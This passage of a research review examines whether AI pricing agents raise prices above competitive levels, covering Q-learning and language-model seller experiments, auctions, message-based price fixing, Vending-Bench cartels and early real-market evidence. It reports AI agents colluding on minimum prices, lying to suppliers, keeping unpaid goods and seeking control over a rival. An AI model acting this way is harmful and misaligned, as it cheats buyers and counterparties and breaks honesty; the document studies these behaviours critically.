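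The evidence for collusion in Harrington's narrow sense is thin, because the measured reactions are weak and there was no forced price cut. The prices above the monopoly level also look more like mistakes than collusion, since both sellers would have earned more by charging less.

In one respect, though, language-model sellers fit the idea of tacit collusion better than Q-learning sellers do, because they can write down how they expect a rival to react. A Q-learning seller's table of numbers contains no such explicit expectation. Bichler and colleagues report that, when prices were high, their language-model sellers often reasoned that a profitable undercut would lead the rival to charge less in future, and sometimes decided against undercutting for that reason.

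A seller's written reasoning may not match its behavior. In one of Lee and Park's markets with three sellers, all Claude Sonnet 4.5, each seller mentioned both rivals in its reasoning. Yet one seller's past prices helped predict another's in only one of the six possible ordered pairs. A seller that does not react to its rivals is not punishing them, even if it writes about them. GPT-5 sellers, by contrast, wrote about all their rivals and reacted to all of them in most runs.

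Other researchers are more careful with the word "collusion". Bichler and colleagues avoid it because of its legal meaning, and *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the findings of Fish and colleagues as "collusive-like outcomes". For now, "supracompetitive pricing" is the safer term because it covers everything the experiments measured and leaves open whether a price cut would have been punished.

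The word "collusion" also matters to firms that use these models. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether using it to help set prices would lead them to collude with other sellers. It replied that it would not help them collude or form a cartel. That may be true of cartels, which require an agreement, but a merchant could easily take the reply as a promise of competitive prices.

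## What raises or lowers language-model sellers' prices?

In the main experiment by Fish and colleagues, both sellers ran the same model, saw each other's past prices and aimed for long-run profit. Competing firms are likely to differ in at least some of these ways. Several experiments in 2026 therefore varied the number of sellers, their patience, the information they had and the models they ran.

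### Patient and impatient sellers

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* starts with a model in which two sellers follow a grim trigger and can charge only the competitive price or one higher price. A seller can therefore undercut only by dropping to the competitive price, which earns it less than the best undercut would. With the test market's profits, this restriction lowers the discount factor δ needed to sustain the monopoly price from 0.39 to about 0.21. Both sellers must be patient enough, so one impatient seller should prevent high prices.

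The researchers tested this in the standard market with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model that they ran on their own computers. In each request, they told the seller which δ to use. Patient sellers had a δ of 0.95 and impatient ones a δ of 0, which gives no weight to future profit. In a further test, both sellers were patient but one could not see its rival's past prices. They ran each pairing ten times.

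| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, one without its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Two impatient | 1.47 | About 0% |

Patience had a large effect on prices here, whereas Fish and colleagues found almost none. A discount factor (δ) of 0 is much harder to misread than their instruction to prefer earlier profit.

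The result for the mixed pair is in the direction the theory predicts, but it does not fit the theory's claim that a seller with a δ of 0 cannot sustain any price above 1.473. In one typical run, the patient seller charged 1.653 on average and the impatient one 1.602. By the test market's demand formula, the impatient seller would have earned the most by charging about 1.55. Charging more reduced its profit by roughly 1%, so its price was high partly because of its own small mistake.

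A run ended once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods if that never happened. Because this rule doesn't check whether prices have stopped moving, a run could end while two sellers were still slowly lowering their prices together. In a pilot for *Who Leads and Who Collects*, stopping early would have missed late price changes, more so for some models than for others.

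### What each seller can see

A rival can punish a price cut only if it notices it. In the model, suppose the rival notices with probability ρ. The threshold for δ becomes

gain from undercutting / (gain from undercutting + ρ × loss from punishment)

Here the gain is the extra profit in the period of the price cut, and the loss is the profit at the higher price minus the competitive profit. With the test market's numbers, the threshold is 0.21 if the rival always notices a cut, 0.35 if it notices half the time, and 0.73 if it notices one cut in ten. So when one seller has poor information, the other has more reason to undercut.

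In the experiment, hiding the rival's prices from one seller reduced the price increase from 22% to 7%. That seller could still learn something about its rival from its own sales, which fall when the rival charges less.

Bichler and colleagues changed several parts of the set-up separately. They began with two sellers much like those of Fish and colleagues, running Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each seller saw a raw history, a list of the last 100 periods with both sellers' prices, and named one price per period. The alternatives were:

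- a summarized history, with one row for each price the seller had charged, showing how often it had charged that price and what it had sold and earned on average
- a history without the rival's prices
- a lottery over 21 possible prices, from which a program then drew the actual price
- a new decision only every 50 periods

The table shows average prices in the standard market on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Each set-up had five runs.

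| Set-up | Price index |
|---|---|
| Single price, raw history, rival's prices visible | 0.97 |
| Lottery instead of a single price | 1.07 |
| Rival's prices hidden | 0.56 |
| Summarized history | 0.53 |
| Summarized history, rival's prices hidden | 0.31 |
| The same, with a lottery | 0.24 |
| The same, with a lottery and a decision every 50 periods | 0.14 |

Asking the sellers for a lottery did not lower prices by itself. The sellers' information mattered much more. Shortening the raw history to five periods did not lower prices either, so how a history is organized seems to matter more than its length. A raw history shows what the rival did after each price change. A summary mostly loses that order, so the seller can learn what a price has earned on average but little about how its rival reacts.

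The sellers' notes fit this explanation. With raw histories and visible prices, the sellers wrote about the rival in 96 to 99% of their notes, for example about price wars or how the rival might respond. With summaries and hidden prices, they did so in only 3 to 6%.

Some of these estimates are rough. When the researchers hid only the rival's prices, individual runs ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93, and the highest was within the range of the original set-up. The figure of 0.14 covers the last 100 periods, in which each seller made only two decisions per run. But profits fell along with prices, and the sellers with low prices had much less to gain from changing them. Consumer surplus, the value buyers got from their purchases beyond what they paid, rose from 47% of its competitive level in the original set-up to 92% in the last one.

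The high-price sellers had also largely stopped experimenting. In the original set-up, they repeated their previous price in 92% of their last 50 decisions, compared with 55% for sellers that had summaries and hidden prices and named a single price. Some of the high prices may therefore have lasted because the sellers were no longer looking for better ones.

The contrast was even sharper in a market with identical goods, where each unit cost 0.10 to make and buyers would pay up to 0.36. Sellers who saw raw histories and the rival's prices charged 0.322 on average. Sellers who chose a new lottery every 25 or 50 periods from summaries, without seeing the rival's prices, charged about 0.113, one step above cost on their price list.

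Bichler and colleagues then wrote a simple program to imitate the sellers that updated every 25 periods. It keeps more than half of its previous lottery, favors recently profitable prices, and is biased against prices above its usual one. Against the same opponents, its final prices differed from the language model's by 0.020 on average, about one and a half steps on the price list. The program doesn't represent its rival's reasoning, so the language model may not have done so either.

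### More sellers

Undercutting becomes more tempting as the number of sellers grows. In the standard market, a seller whose three rivals charge the monopoly price can raise its profit from 0.20 to about 0.355 by undercutting them. With four sellers, a grim trigger strategy can sustain the monopoly price only if the discount factor δ is at least about 0.56, compared with 0.39 for two sellers.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that three patient sellers charged 36% more than the competitive price, four charged 11% more and five charged 3% more. But it measures all three percentages against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Adding sellers to this market lowers the competitive price, so the percentages are too small. The table shows them recalculated with the market's demand formula.

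| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Average price charged | Reported increase | Recalculated increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

With three sellers, the price reached the monopoly level exactly. Four sellers raised the price by about the same percentage as two did, and five still charged well above the competitive level. The price for five sellers is an underestimate, because it is the lowest of their five prices in the final period.

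Prices took longer to settle when there were more sellers. Two sellers met the stopping rule after 195 periods on average, three after 208 and four after 542, while five never met it. Part of the delay arises because the rule compares every pair of sellers, and the number of pairs rises from one with two sellers to ten with five.

Bichler and colleagues also ran larger markets with identical goods, once each. Three sellers with raw histories and visible prices repeatedly undercut each other and then raised their prices again, and the lowest price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 periods. Four such sellers all settled at the maximum of 0.36, the monopoly price, from period 74 onwards. One run of each market is not enough to establish that four sellers usually charge more than three.

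### Different models in the same market

*Who Leads and Who Collects* compares Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Each was its provider's cheapest model, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the results may not apply to the providers' stronger models. The market is the standard one with four sellers, a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The sellers received data on the last 20 periods, including all four prices, and instructions to pursue long-run profit. Each of the 11 combinations of models was run 20 times for 200 periods, and the results cover the last 50 periods of each run.

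When all four sellers ran the same model, the outcomes differed widely:

| Model | Profit gain (Δ) | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | None |

The GPT sellers had the lowest profit and the highest prices. In 14 of their 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, where most potential buyers bought nothing. The sellers' plans contained only a rule to stay close to their rivals' prices, with no profit calculations. Buyers were worse off than under a monopoly, even though the market would look competitive judged by Δ alone.

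Gemini sellers also priced too high in some runs. They always opened at 3.00, and in 4 of 20 runs they stayed there, earning less than half of the competitive profit. In their notes, they described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. By the market's demand formula, a seller that cut its price to 1.80 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned about 16 times as much in that period. The sellers apparently never checked this, so no threat of punishment is needed to explain why they kept their prices at 3.00.

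In the other markets, too, the final price depended heavily on the first 30 periods. Claude sellers always opened at 2.50, then cut their prices quickly, as did Gemini sellers. After period 30, both almost stopped changing their prices. When a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. Many of these undercuts seem to have been two cents or less, so the sellers may have been ignoring trivial cuts. Still, there is little sign that sellers kept prices up by regularly punishing undercuts.

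A model's results depend on its instructions and information as well as on the model itself, so the paper's conclusion that collusion is a property of the model is too strong. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a Δ of 0.79 in the paper but a much lower Δ in Lee and Park's three-seller markets. Bichler and colleagues moved a single model from near-monopoly to near-competitive prices by changing its set-up.

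### Does mixing models lower prices?

Sellers with different models might find it harder to settle on a common price. The next table compares each mixed market with the average of the single-model markets for the same models. Mixed markets with two models had two sellers of each.

| Models | Δ | Δ in single-model markets | Price | Price in single-model markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 2.10 |
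| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 1.90 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 1.71 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 2.46 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 2.27 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2.07 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 2.08 |

Mixing different models in a market did not reliably reduce profits. Across all runs, the average Δ was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The three markets that paired Gemini with another model were more profitable than the single-model average. Gemini starts at the highest price and also stops cutting at the highest price, so the whole market tends to settle higher. Claude starts lower, and DeepSeek readily undercuts it in the early periods, which pulls Claude's price down further before Claude stops reacting.

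However, average prices were lower in all seven mixed markets than in the corresponding single-model markets. The differences were small without GPT and large with it, mainly because sellers in GPT-only markets charged far more than the monopoly price. Lowering prices that are above the monopoly level can help buyers without reducing sellers' profits. Where the models were already good at earning high profits, mixing changed little for buyers in this experiment.

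These comparisons are uncertain because none of the seven differences in Δ remains significant in the paper's main test after correction for multiple comparisons. The result for all four models has the best support, since it remains significant in a second test and was nearly the same in two separate batches of runs. For Gemini and GPT, however, mixing reduced Δ by 0.30 in one batch and increased it by 0.43 in the other.

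*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* also paired models of different sizes, which barely lowered prices. When a 32-billion-parameter model faced a 14-billion-parameter one, both patient, the average price was 1.775, compared with 1.80 for two identical sellers. The larger model set the price and the smaller one followed, but prices took more than twice as long to settle.

### The seller that keeps the price up

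In the market with Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. Under the demand formula, a price 6 cents lower increases sales by 27% and reduces the margin by only 7%. The DeepSeek sellers had a Δ of 0.87 and the Gemini sellers 0.59, and Gemini was ahead in 1 of 20 runs.

The Gemini sellers could have closed this gap by matching the lower price, but they rarely reacted once prices had settled. They also earned less than the Claude sellers when the two models shared a market. Economists know this pattern from theories of price leadership, in which the firm that holds the price up loses sales to firms that charge slightly less. The GPT sellers earned less than any partner because they moved toward their rivals' prices too late, so they were often too expensive after a cut and too cheap after an increase.

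Leading can still raise a seller's profit. When all four sellers ran DeepSeek, each had a Δ of 0.24. When two ran Gemini instead, their Δ was 0.59. Two firms that switched from DeepSeek to Gemini would therefore have gained, even though their rivals gained more.

Bichler and colleagues found a similar division of profit between sellers that ran the same model with different set-ups. In the market with identical goods, they paired a seller that read a raw history and named a price with one that read a summary and chose a lottery. Both decided every period. When both saw each other's prices, they reached the maximum price of 0.36 after about 45 periods. The first seller then stayed at that price, while the second charged one step less about a third of the time and took the whole market in those periods. The second seller earned 66% of the profit.

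When the researchers hid the first seller's prices from the second, a cycle developed. The first seller raised its price and kept it high, which let the second charge more too. The first seller sometimes undercut the second to win back customers, then returned to the high price. Bichler and colleagues call this "anchor-and-harvest". The lowest price averaged 0.26 in the last 100 periods, far above the cost of 0.10, and the second seller earned 71% of the profit. Hiding prices had brought two identical sellers much closer to competition, but here a seller could follow its rival's price increases just by noticing that its own sales held up.

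The researchers ran each of these markets only once, and the same type of seller did not always earn more. With GPT-5.6 Terra and moderate reasoning, a seller with a raw history earned 96% of the profit against one with a summary. When Gemini 3 Flash ran both sellers, the one with the summary earned 86%.

### From self-play to mixed markets

Self-play, in which every seller runs the same pricing system, is a reasonable guide to markets where competitors buy the same software and use the same settings, but it can be badly misleading about other markets. Bichler and colleagues tested this in the standard two-seller market by running their original language-model seller against a series of opponents, two to six times each. Prices are again on the scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly).

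| Opponent | Language model's price | Opponent's price |
|---|---|---|
| The same language-model seller | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| A seller that always charges about the monopoly price | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| Exp3, which learns from its own profits and keeps testing prices at random | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| PPO | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| UCB | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Regret matching, which also learns from prices it did not charge | 0.04 | 0.05 |

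The language model's price depended almost entirely on its opponent. It undercut a seller that held a fixed high price, but ended up at the competitive price against a fast learner that would undercut it in turn. The UCB results in particular suggest that self-play is a poor guide to how different algorithms price against each other. Two UCB sellers kept prices near the maximum in the market with identical goods, and two of these language-model sellers also charged high prices there. When UCB faced the language model in the standard market, prices were much closer to the competitive level.

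*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* likewise found lower prices when its language model faced a Q-learning seller. Prices were 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learning seller had stopped learning and 8% above it when that seller was still learning. The paper says this pairing disrupts collusion entirely. But when one seller could not see its rival's prices, the paper counted a slightly smaller increase, 7%, as medium collusion. The runs also lasted only 1,000 periods, and Q-learning sellers usually need hundreds of thousands to settle.

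Self-play can also make a seller look more competitive than it is. The sellers that chose a new lottery every 25 periods charged about 0.113 against each other. Most pairings of conventional learning programs also end up near cost, including most of those with PPO, which explicitly maximizes long-run profit. But programs that learn only from their own profits approach cost slowly. When Bichler and colleagues paired the language model with four such programs for 2,000 periods, buyers paid between 0.142 and 0.173 at the end.

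The language model earned 71 to 72% of the profit over those 2,000 periods by undercutting rivals that were still experimenting with high prices. A firm would have good reason to buy such software, and customers would still pay less than with two sellers that both hold prices high. If the firm's rivals then bought the same software, prices should fall further. In the set-up that Fish and colleagues used, the same sequence of purchases could instead raise prices from fairly low to nearly the monopoly level.

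## What else do agents find in a market without being told?

Charging a high price is one way to earn more than competition allows. Sellers can also divide products among themselves, bidders in an auction can keep their bids low, and rivals who can message each other can agree on a minimum price. Researchers have tested whether agents find such strategies when told only to seek profit. In several experiments, the set-up or the wording also pointed the agents toward coordination.

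### Dividing the products

In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two language-model sellers choose how much of each of two products to make. The price of each product was 100 minus half its total output. In the main set-up, Seller 1 could make product A for 40 per unit and product B for 50, while Seller 2 had the opposite costs. The instructions made long-run profit the top priority. The sellers saw market data from up to 15 past rounds and kept notes, but they could not send messages or see each other's profits. Each run lasted 50 rounds, though the sellers didn't know this.

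The price formula gives these results for a single round:

| Situation | Price of A | Price of B | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete in both products | 63.3 | 63.3 | 1,444 | 1,444 |
| Each makes only its cheaper product | 70 | 70 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Seller 2 also makes 20 units of A | 60 | 70 | 1,200 | 2,000 |

Dividing the products raises each seller's profit by 25%. A seller that returns to the other product gains 200 in that round, but loses 356 in every later round if its rival returns too and both go back to competing.

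In one run with GPT-4.1, the sellers divided the products completely. Consumer surplus was 73% of its competitive level, close to the 67% expected under monopoly prices. Sellers could specialize without colluding because their costs differ, and even under competition each would supply 64% of the product it makes more cheaply. But Lin and colleagues also found market division in a run where the costs were 49 and 50, so specializing saved almost nothing. Across six models, many divided the products, but only a few cut output enough to harm buyers.

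Lin and colleagues conclude that the sellers stayed out of each other's markets because they understood that returning would provoke retaliation. Some of the sellers' notes support this. One GPT-4.1 seller, for example, planned to watch for "sudden retaliation" from its rival. But the researchers never forced a seller to return to see how its rival would respond. One Claude 3.7 Sonnet seller also wrote that going back to its abandoned product now looked more profitable.

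The instructions also helped, since they came close to suggesting market division. They said that making very little of a product, "or even none", might be justified if this raised profit, especially when costs were high. But they also recommended changing quantities by 15 to 20 units as an experiment. A seller that tried this with its abandoned product would have discovered the short-run gain from returning, which is largest at 20 units.

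### Bidding low in auctions

Bidders can raise their profits by competing less for what they buy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learning programs bid repeatedly for an item worth 1 to each. Each program was designed to maximize its own discounted profit. The programs could not send messages, and they kept no record of past auctions beyond one running estimate for each possible bid. After each auction, they were told only whether they had won and what they paid.

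In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. With bids in steps of 0.05, competition should push both bids to 0.95. In 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each, two learning programs' bids averaged only 0.24. Each program earned about 0.38 per auction, compared with 0.025 under competition. In second-price auctions, where the winner pays the loser's bid, the same programs bid competitively.

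Banchio and Skrzypacz trace the difference to what happens after one program outbids the other. Suppose both bid 0.20, then one tries a higher bid and wins. The loser now earns nothing, so it starts trying other bids. In a first-price auction, the winner learns to win by as little as possible, so its bid moves toward 0.25, and the two are likely to match again at a low bid. In a second-price auction, the winner pays 0.20 whatever it bid, so it has no reason to lower its bid, and the loser has to bid higher to catch up.

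Outdated estimates also bring bids back down, much as they did in the coupled price cycles of Banchio and Mantegazza's sellers. If both bidders move from 0.30 to 0.40, each earns less, but their estimates for 0.30 still reflect what they earned when both bid 0.30, so both soon return to that bid.

Telling both bidders the lowest bid that would have won made synchronous learning possible, and bids rose to competitive levels. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it switched its display-advertising auctions to the first-price format.

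The same information may not be enough to make language models bid competitively. Fish and colleagues also told their GPT-4 bidders the lowest winning bid after each auction, but some of them still bid below the competitive level, depending on how their instructions were worded.

Low bids among Q-learning programs may also depend on the version of Q-learning and the number of bidders. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) describes the low revenue as a result for specific versions of Q-learning, when both bidders use the same version. Adding a third bidder raised revenue in Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auctions but did not make them competitive.

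### Holding back in securities trading

A trader who knows what a security is worth faces a similar choice. Buying heavily moves the price toward the true value and uses up the advantage, so informed traders earn more as a group if each trades cautiously.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated traders using Q-learning programs that pursued their own profit and could not send messages. The programs earned profits above the competitive level in two ways. When there was little random trading to obscure the price, they learned to respond to unusual prices with aggressive trading, which punished a rival that had traded too much. When random trading hid what rivals were doing, they all made the same mistake of giving up on aggressive trades too soon after some lost money through bad luck.

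Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presents research from October 2026, featuring Dou and Goldstein, on a more active strategy in which informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors. These investors buy because prices have risen and sell because prices have fallen. In principle, speculators can buy together to start a rise, then sell to the investors it attracts. They would have to predict how other people will react, whereas the bidders in Banchio and Skrzypacz's auctions only had to keep their own bids low.

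### Agreeing by message

Language models can also coordinate in words if they can send messages. In *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, six language models traded for eight rounds as three buyers and three sellers, each with the goal of maximizing its own total profit. They were told that they could message each other through a channel like WhatsApp or stay silent, but not what to use the channel for.

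With each of the 13 models tested, sellers used the channel to propose minimum prices or to take turns at the best trades. One Grok 4 seller suggested a minimum of $25 and asked the others to agree. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, read the records and gave each agent an "illegality score" out of 10. The share of games with a score of at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4.

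The quoted messages leave little doubt that sellers tried to fix prices, but the percentages are less reliable. The scores are o3's ratings of the conversation and don't measure whether buyers paid more. o3 gave some high scores to a seller and a buyer who had agreed on a price with each other. In one such game, Claude Opus 4 scored 9 for arranging to ask 40 while the buyer bid 64, so that they would trade at the midpoint of 52. Such deals may shut out other sellers, but they are also ordinary bargaining. The instructions may also have encouraged collusion, because they described each agent as "solely" an execution algorithm and risk checks as outside its job.

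*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared markets with and without messages. Five sellers could each supply one unit per round at a cost of 80, and five buyers valued a unit at 100. The sellers aimed to maximize profit by the end of round 30. In the basic version, each seller could send one message per round to all the others. All the agents used GPT-4.1, and the researchers ran ten sessions of each version. In some versions they added a monitor that read the messages, or a warning from the seller's chief executive.

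| Version | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 | 613 |
| Messages | 90.52 | 451 |
| Messages and a monitor | 86.24 | 365 |
| Messages and executive pressure | 96.26 | 378 |
| Messages, a monitor and executive pressure | 96.16 | 450 |

Sellers that could send messages asked for higher prices, and their prices became more alike over time. This looks like a strategy for raising profits, but they earned less in total than sellers without messages, apparently because they made fewer trades. A rough calculation from the averages suggests about 43 of a possible 150 trades with messages and 79 without. The uncertainty ranges for both price and profit are wide and overlap.

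Agrawal and colleagues treat 90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the sellers' cost and the buyers' value. But with five units for sale and five buyers, any price from 80 to 100 would clear the market. An average price of 90.52 is therefore weak evidence of harm to buyers. The sellers' coordination is easier to see in their messages and asking prices.

The researchers acknowledge that they expected capable models to take the message channel as "an implicit nudge" to collude. The executive gave sellers a much stronger nudge by warning that management was tracking the average price of their trades and would decommission them if their margins were too low. This gave sellers a direct incentive to charge high prices, even when doing so reduced total profit.

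Anthropic has reported collusion in tests of its own Claude models. Its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments on groups of Claude agents, including a pricing game, and warns that harmless quirks in single agents might add up to harmful results. According to Infobae's *Anthropic detecta que sus agentes de IA se enfrentan entre sí* (2026), the agents in the game had the same wholesale costs and the goal of maximizing their individual profit. When they had a private channel, they soon agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic restricted communication, they kept coordinating through a public board and matched each other's prices to the cent.

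Identical prices alone would not show coordination. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese summary of the study, notes that agents built on the same model tend to behave alike, and sellers with equal costs would also charge similar prices if they were competing. The agreements in the private channel are stronger evidence because the agents stated their aims.

### A year of running vending machines

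The company Andon Labs runs a longer and more open-ended simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a language model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The model starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, negotiate with them and set prices. Its score is its final bank balance. In a version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

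Price cartels have appeared in the Arena repeatedly during 2026. Futurism, a technology news site, reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed one. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often than its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that when Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 started price collusion. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

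Agents also broke their agreements. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a game between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Nobody had suggested this either. Proposing a minimum price and then undercutting it can earn more than keeping to it, at least until the others notice.

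None of the three models in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) colluded. Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times in its tests and rejected it every time. Opus 5.5 still knew how to collude, since it kept considering it. The two models faced different rivals, which may explain part of the difference, and Opus 5.5 played only four Arena games.

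Opus 5.5 still lied while negotiating with one supplier. It multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous supplier's prices. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers and kept goods it had never paid for. Nobody had suggested these tactics. They do not require a rival's cooperation, so an agent can use them even where collusion is impossible.

However, models could succeed without being dishonest. When models ran the business alone, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance, $15,515, and Andon Labs found that it never lied.

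### From a profit goal to coordination

These experiments suggest a general argument about why agents coordinate when nobody has asked them to:

1. An agent has a broad goal, such as profit, and its instructions do not rule out coordination.
2. Coordination would raise profit in its market.
3. The agent can discover coordination by searching, or already knows about it.
4. So the agent is likely to coordinate, even though nobody requested it.

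Agents can discover coordination through trial and error, and language models can also start from what people have written. Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders used trial and error. They kept no record of a rival's bids and could not retaliate, so they ended up with low bids without any strategy for keeping them low. In the pricing experiments of Calvano and colleagues, many programs used trial and error to learn responses that made undercutting unprofitable. The language-model sellers in the LessWrong experiment had eight rounds, far too few to discover price floors and rotation by chance, and they described both in the vocabulary of human cartels.

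Where a strategy comes from affects how well it suits the market. A program that learns by trial and error usually keeps what has earned it money, although its estimates may be misleading. A language model can apply a familiar idea immediately, even in markets where it does not work. This plausibly explains why sellers in Agrawal and colleagues' study coordinated more but earned less when they had messages. Their behavior does not fit the argument exactly, because the coordination they chose apparently was not profitable.

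Opus 5.5 is a more serious exception. It refused to coordinate even though it had a broad profit goal, it knew about collusion, and its rivals could have received its proposals. The argument therefore also requires that nothing in the agent's training leads it to reject coordination when it thinks of it. Q-learning programs meet this condition because they have no concept of collusion. Whether a language model meets it depends on how the developer trained the model.

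### Did the experiments make collusion too easy?

Researchers usually chose markets in which coordination pays, but that alone does not explain why agents coordinated. In theory, patient bidders could keep bids low in second-price auctions about as easily as in first-price ones, but Q-learning bidders did so only in first-price auctions. The design of a market therefore affects both whether coordination would be profitable and whether a given agent will find it.

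Hints in the set-up are a bigger problem, at least for the language-model experiments. Lin and colleagues mentioned the option of making none of a product, and Agrawal and colleagues gave competing sellers a private channel with no other obvious purpose. Neither group told its agents to collude, but both made the idea easier to think of. Anthropic's public board is a somewhat better test, because real sellers can also see each other's posted prices. Real agents may also have email, so a result that depends on messages can still matter outside the laboratory.

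The models may also have been role-playing. Agrawal and colleagues addressed their models as expert negotiators on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, and the LessWrong agents traded on an invented exchange for unusual assets. A model might recognize such a scene as a story about a cartel and continue the story. Lin and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by choosing a market that rarely appears in textbooks. Role-play cannot explain the Q-learning results, and buyers would pay the same high prices even if a deployed model was playing a part. But a model may behave differently when it believes the money and customers are real, which makes laboratory results a less certain guide to deployment.

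Many agents did not coordinate well, or at all. Agrawal and colleagues' Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers were more willing than GPT-4.1 sellers to compromise with buyers, and the GPT-5 nano sellers in *Who Leads and Who Collects* set prices so high that they lost money. Lin and colleagues argue that regulators should still be concerned if there is any realistic situation in which agents learn to collude. That is a reason to investigate, but the expected harm depends on how often firms use models that collude in markets where collusion works.

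The experimenters had asked the agents for profit, so the agents were doing their job and had not adopted a goal of their own. This makes their behavior much less mysterious. But the experimenters had not said how to earn the profit, so the strategies were still unrequested. A firm that asks its software for profit may not want a cartel, given the legal risk, and may not realize that it needs to say so.

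### Other goals and the question of power

Some AI risk researchers argue that certain means, such as money, are useful for almost any goal. If so, an agent that understands markets can pursue its goal in more ways. The experiments partly support this, because the same knowledge of price floors, turn-taking and false quotes would help any agent that needed money, whether to enrich a company or to fund a hospital.

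However, money was either the goal or the measure of success in every experiment described here. None tested whether an agent with a different goal, such as delivering as much medicine as possible on a fixed budget, would form a cartel to raise funds. Extending the results from profit to other goals is reasonable, but it remains an inference. Agrawal and colleagues' sellers also show that an agent can know a strategy without benefiting from it.

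The findings are not evidence that these agents want power. A Q-learning bidder stores an estimated profit for each possible bid, and these estimates fully explain its low bids. Language models are more complicated, but the profit goal is enough to explain their cartels too. Evidence that an agent wants power would be that it seeks control its task does not reward, or gives up some of its assigned goal to gain control.

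Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for supplies, so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Andon Labs calls this power-seeking, which fairly describes the behavior. But the profit goal could also explain it, because the agent was scored on its bank balance and controlling a competitor's supplies is a good way to increase that balance. A better test would be a simulation in which gaining control over a rival lowers the final balance. If an agent pursued control even then, the profit goal could not explain it.

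## Do pricing algorithms raise prices in real markets?

Pricing software has raised prices in some of the real markets economists have studied and lowered them in others. None of the studies shows that programs taught themselves to collude. In a simulation, the experimenter chooses each seller's program and can stop it, force a price cut or read its notes. Economists who study real markets mostly see only prices, so they have to work out which sellers use pricing software, whether it changed their prices, and whether any increase came from weaker competition or from better forecasts of demand.

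### German petrol stations

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change immediately to a government office, which passes the prices on to apps and websites. The aim was to help drivers find cheap petrol, but stations can also use the data to watch each other. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these prices to study pricing software that became widely available in Germany in 2017.

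No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the economists inferred it from four kinds of behavior: how many times a day a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how strongly its prices reacted to crude-oil prices and to the local weather. For each one, they found the week when the station's behavior changed most sharply. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, explain that a station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

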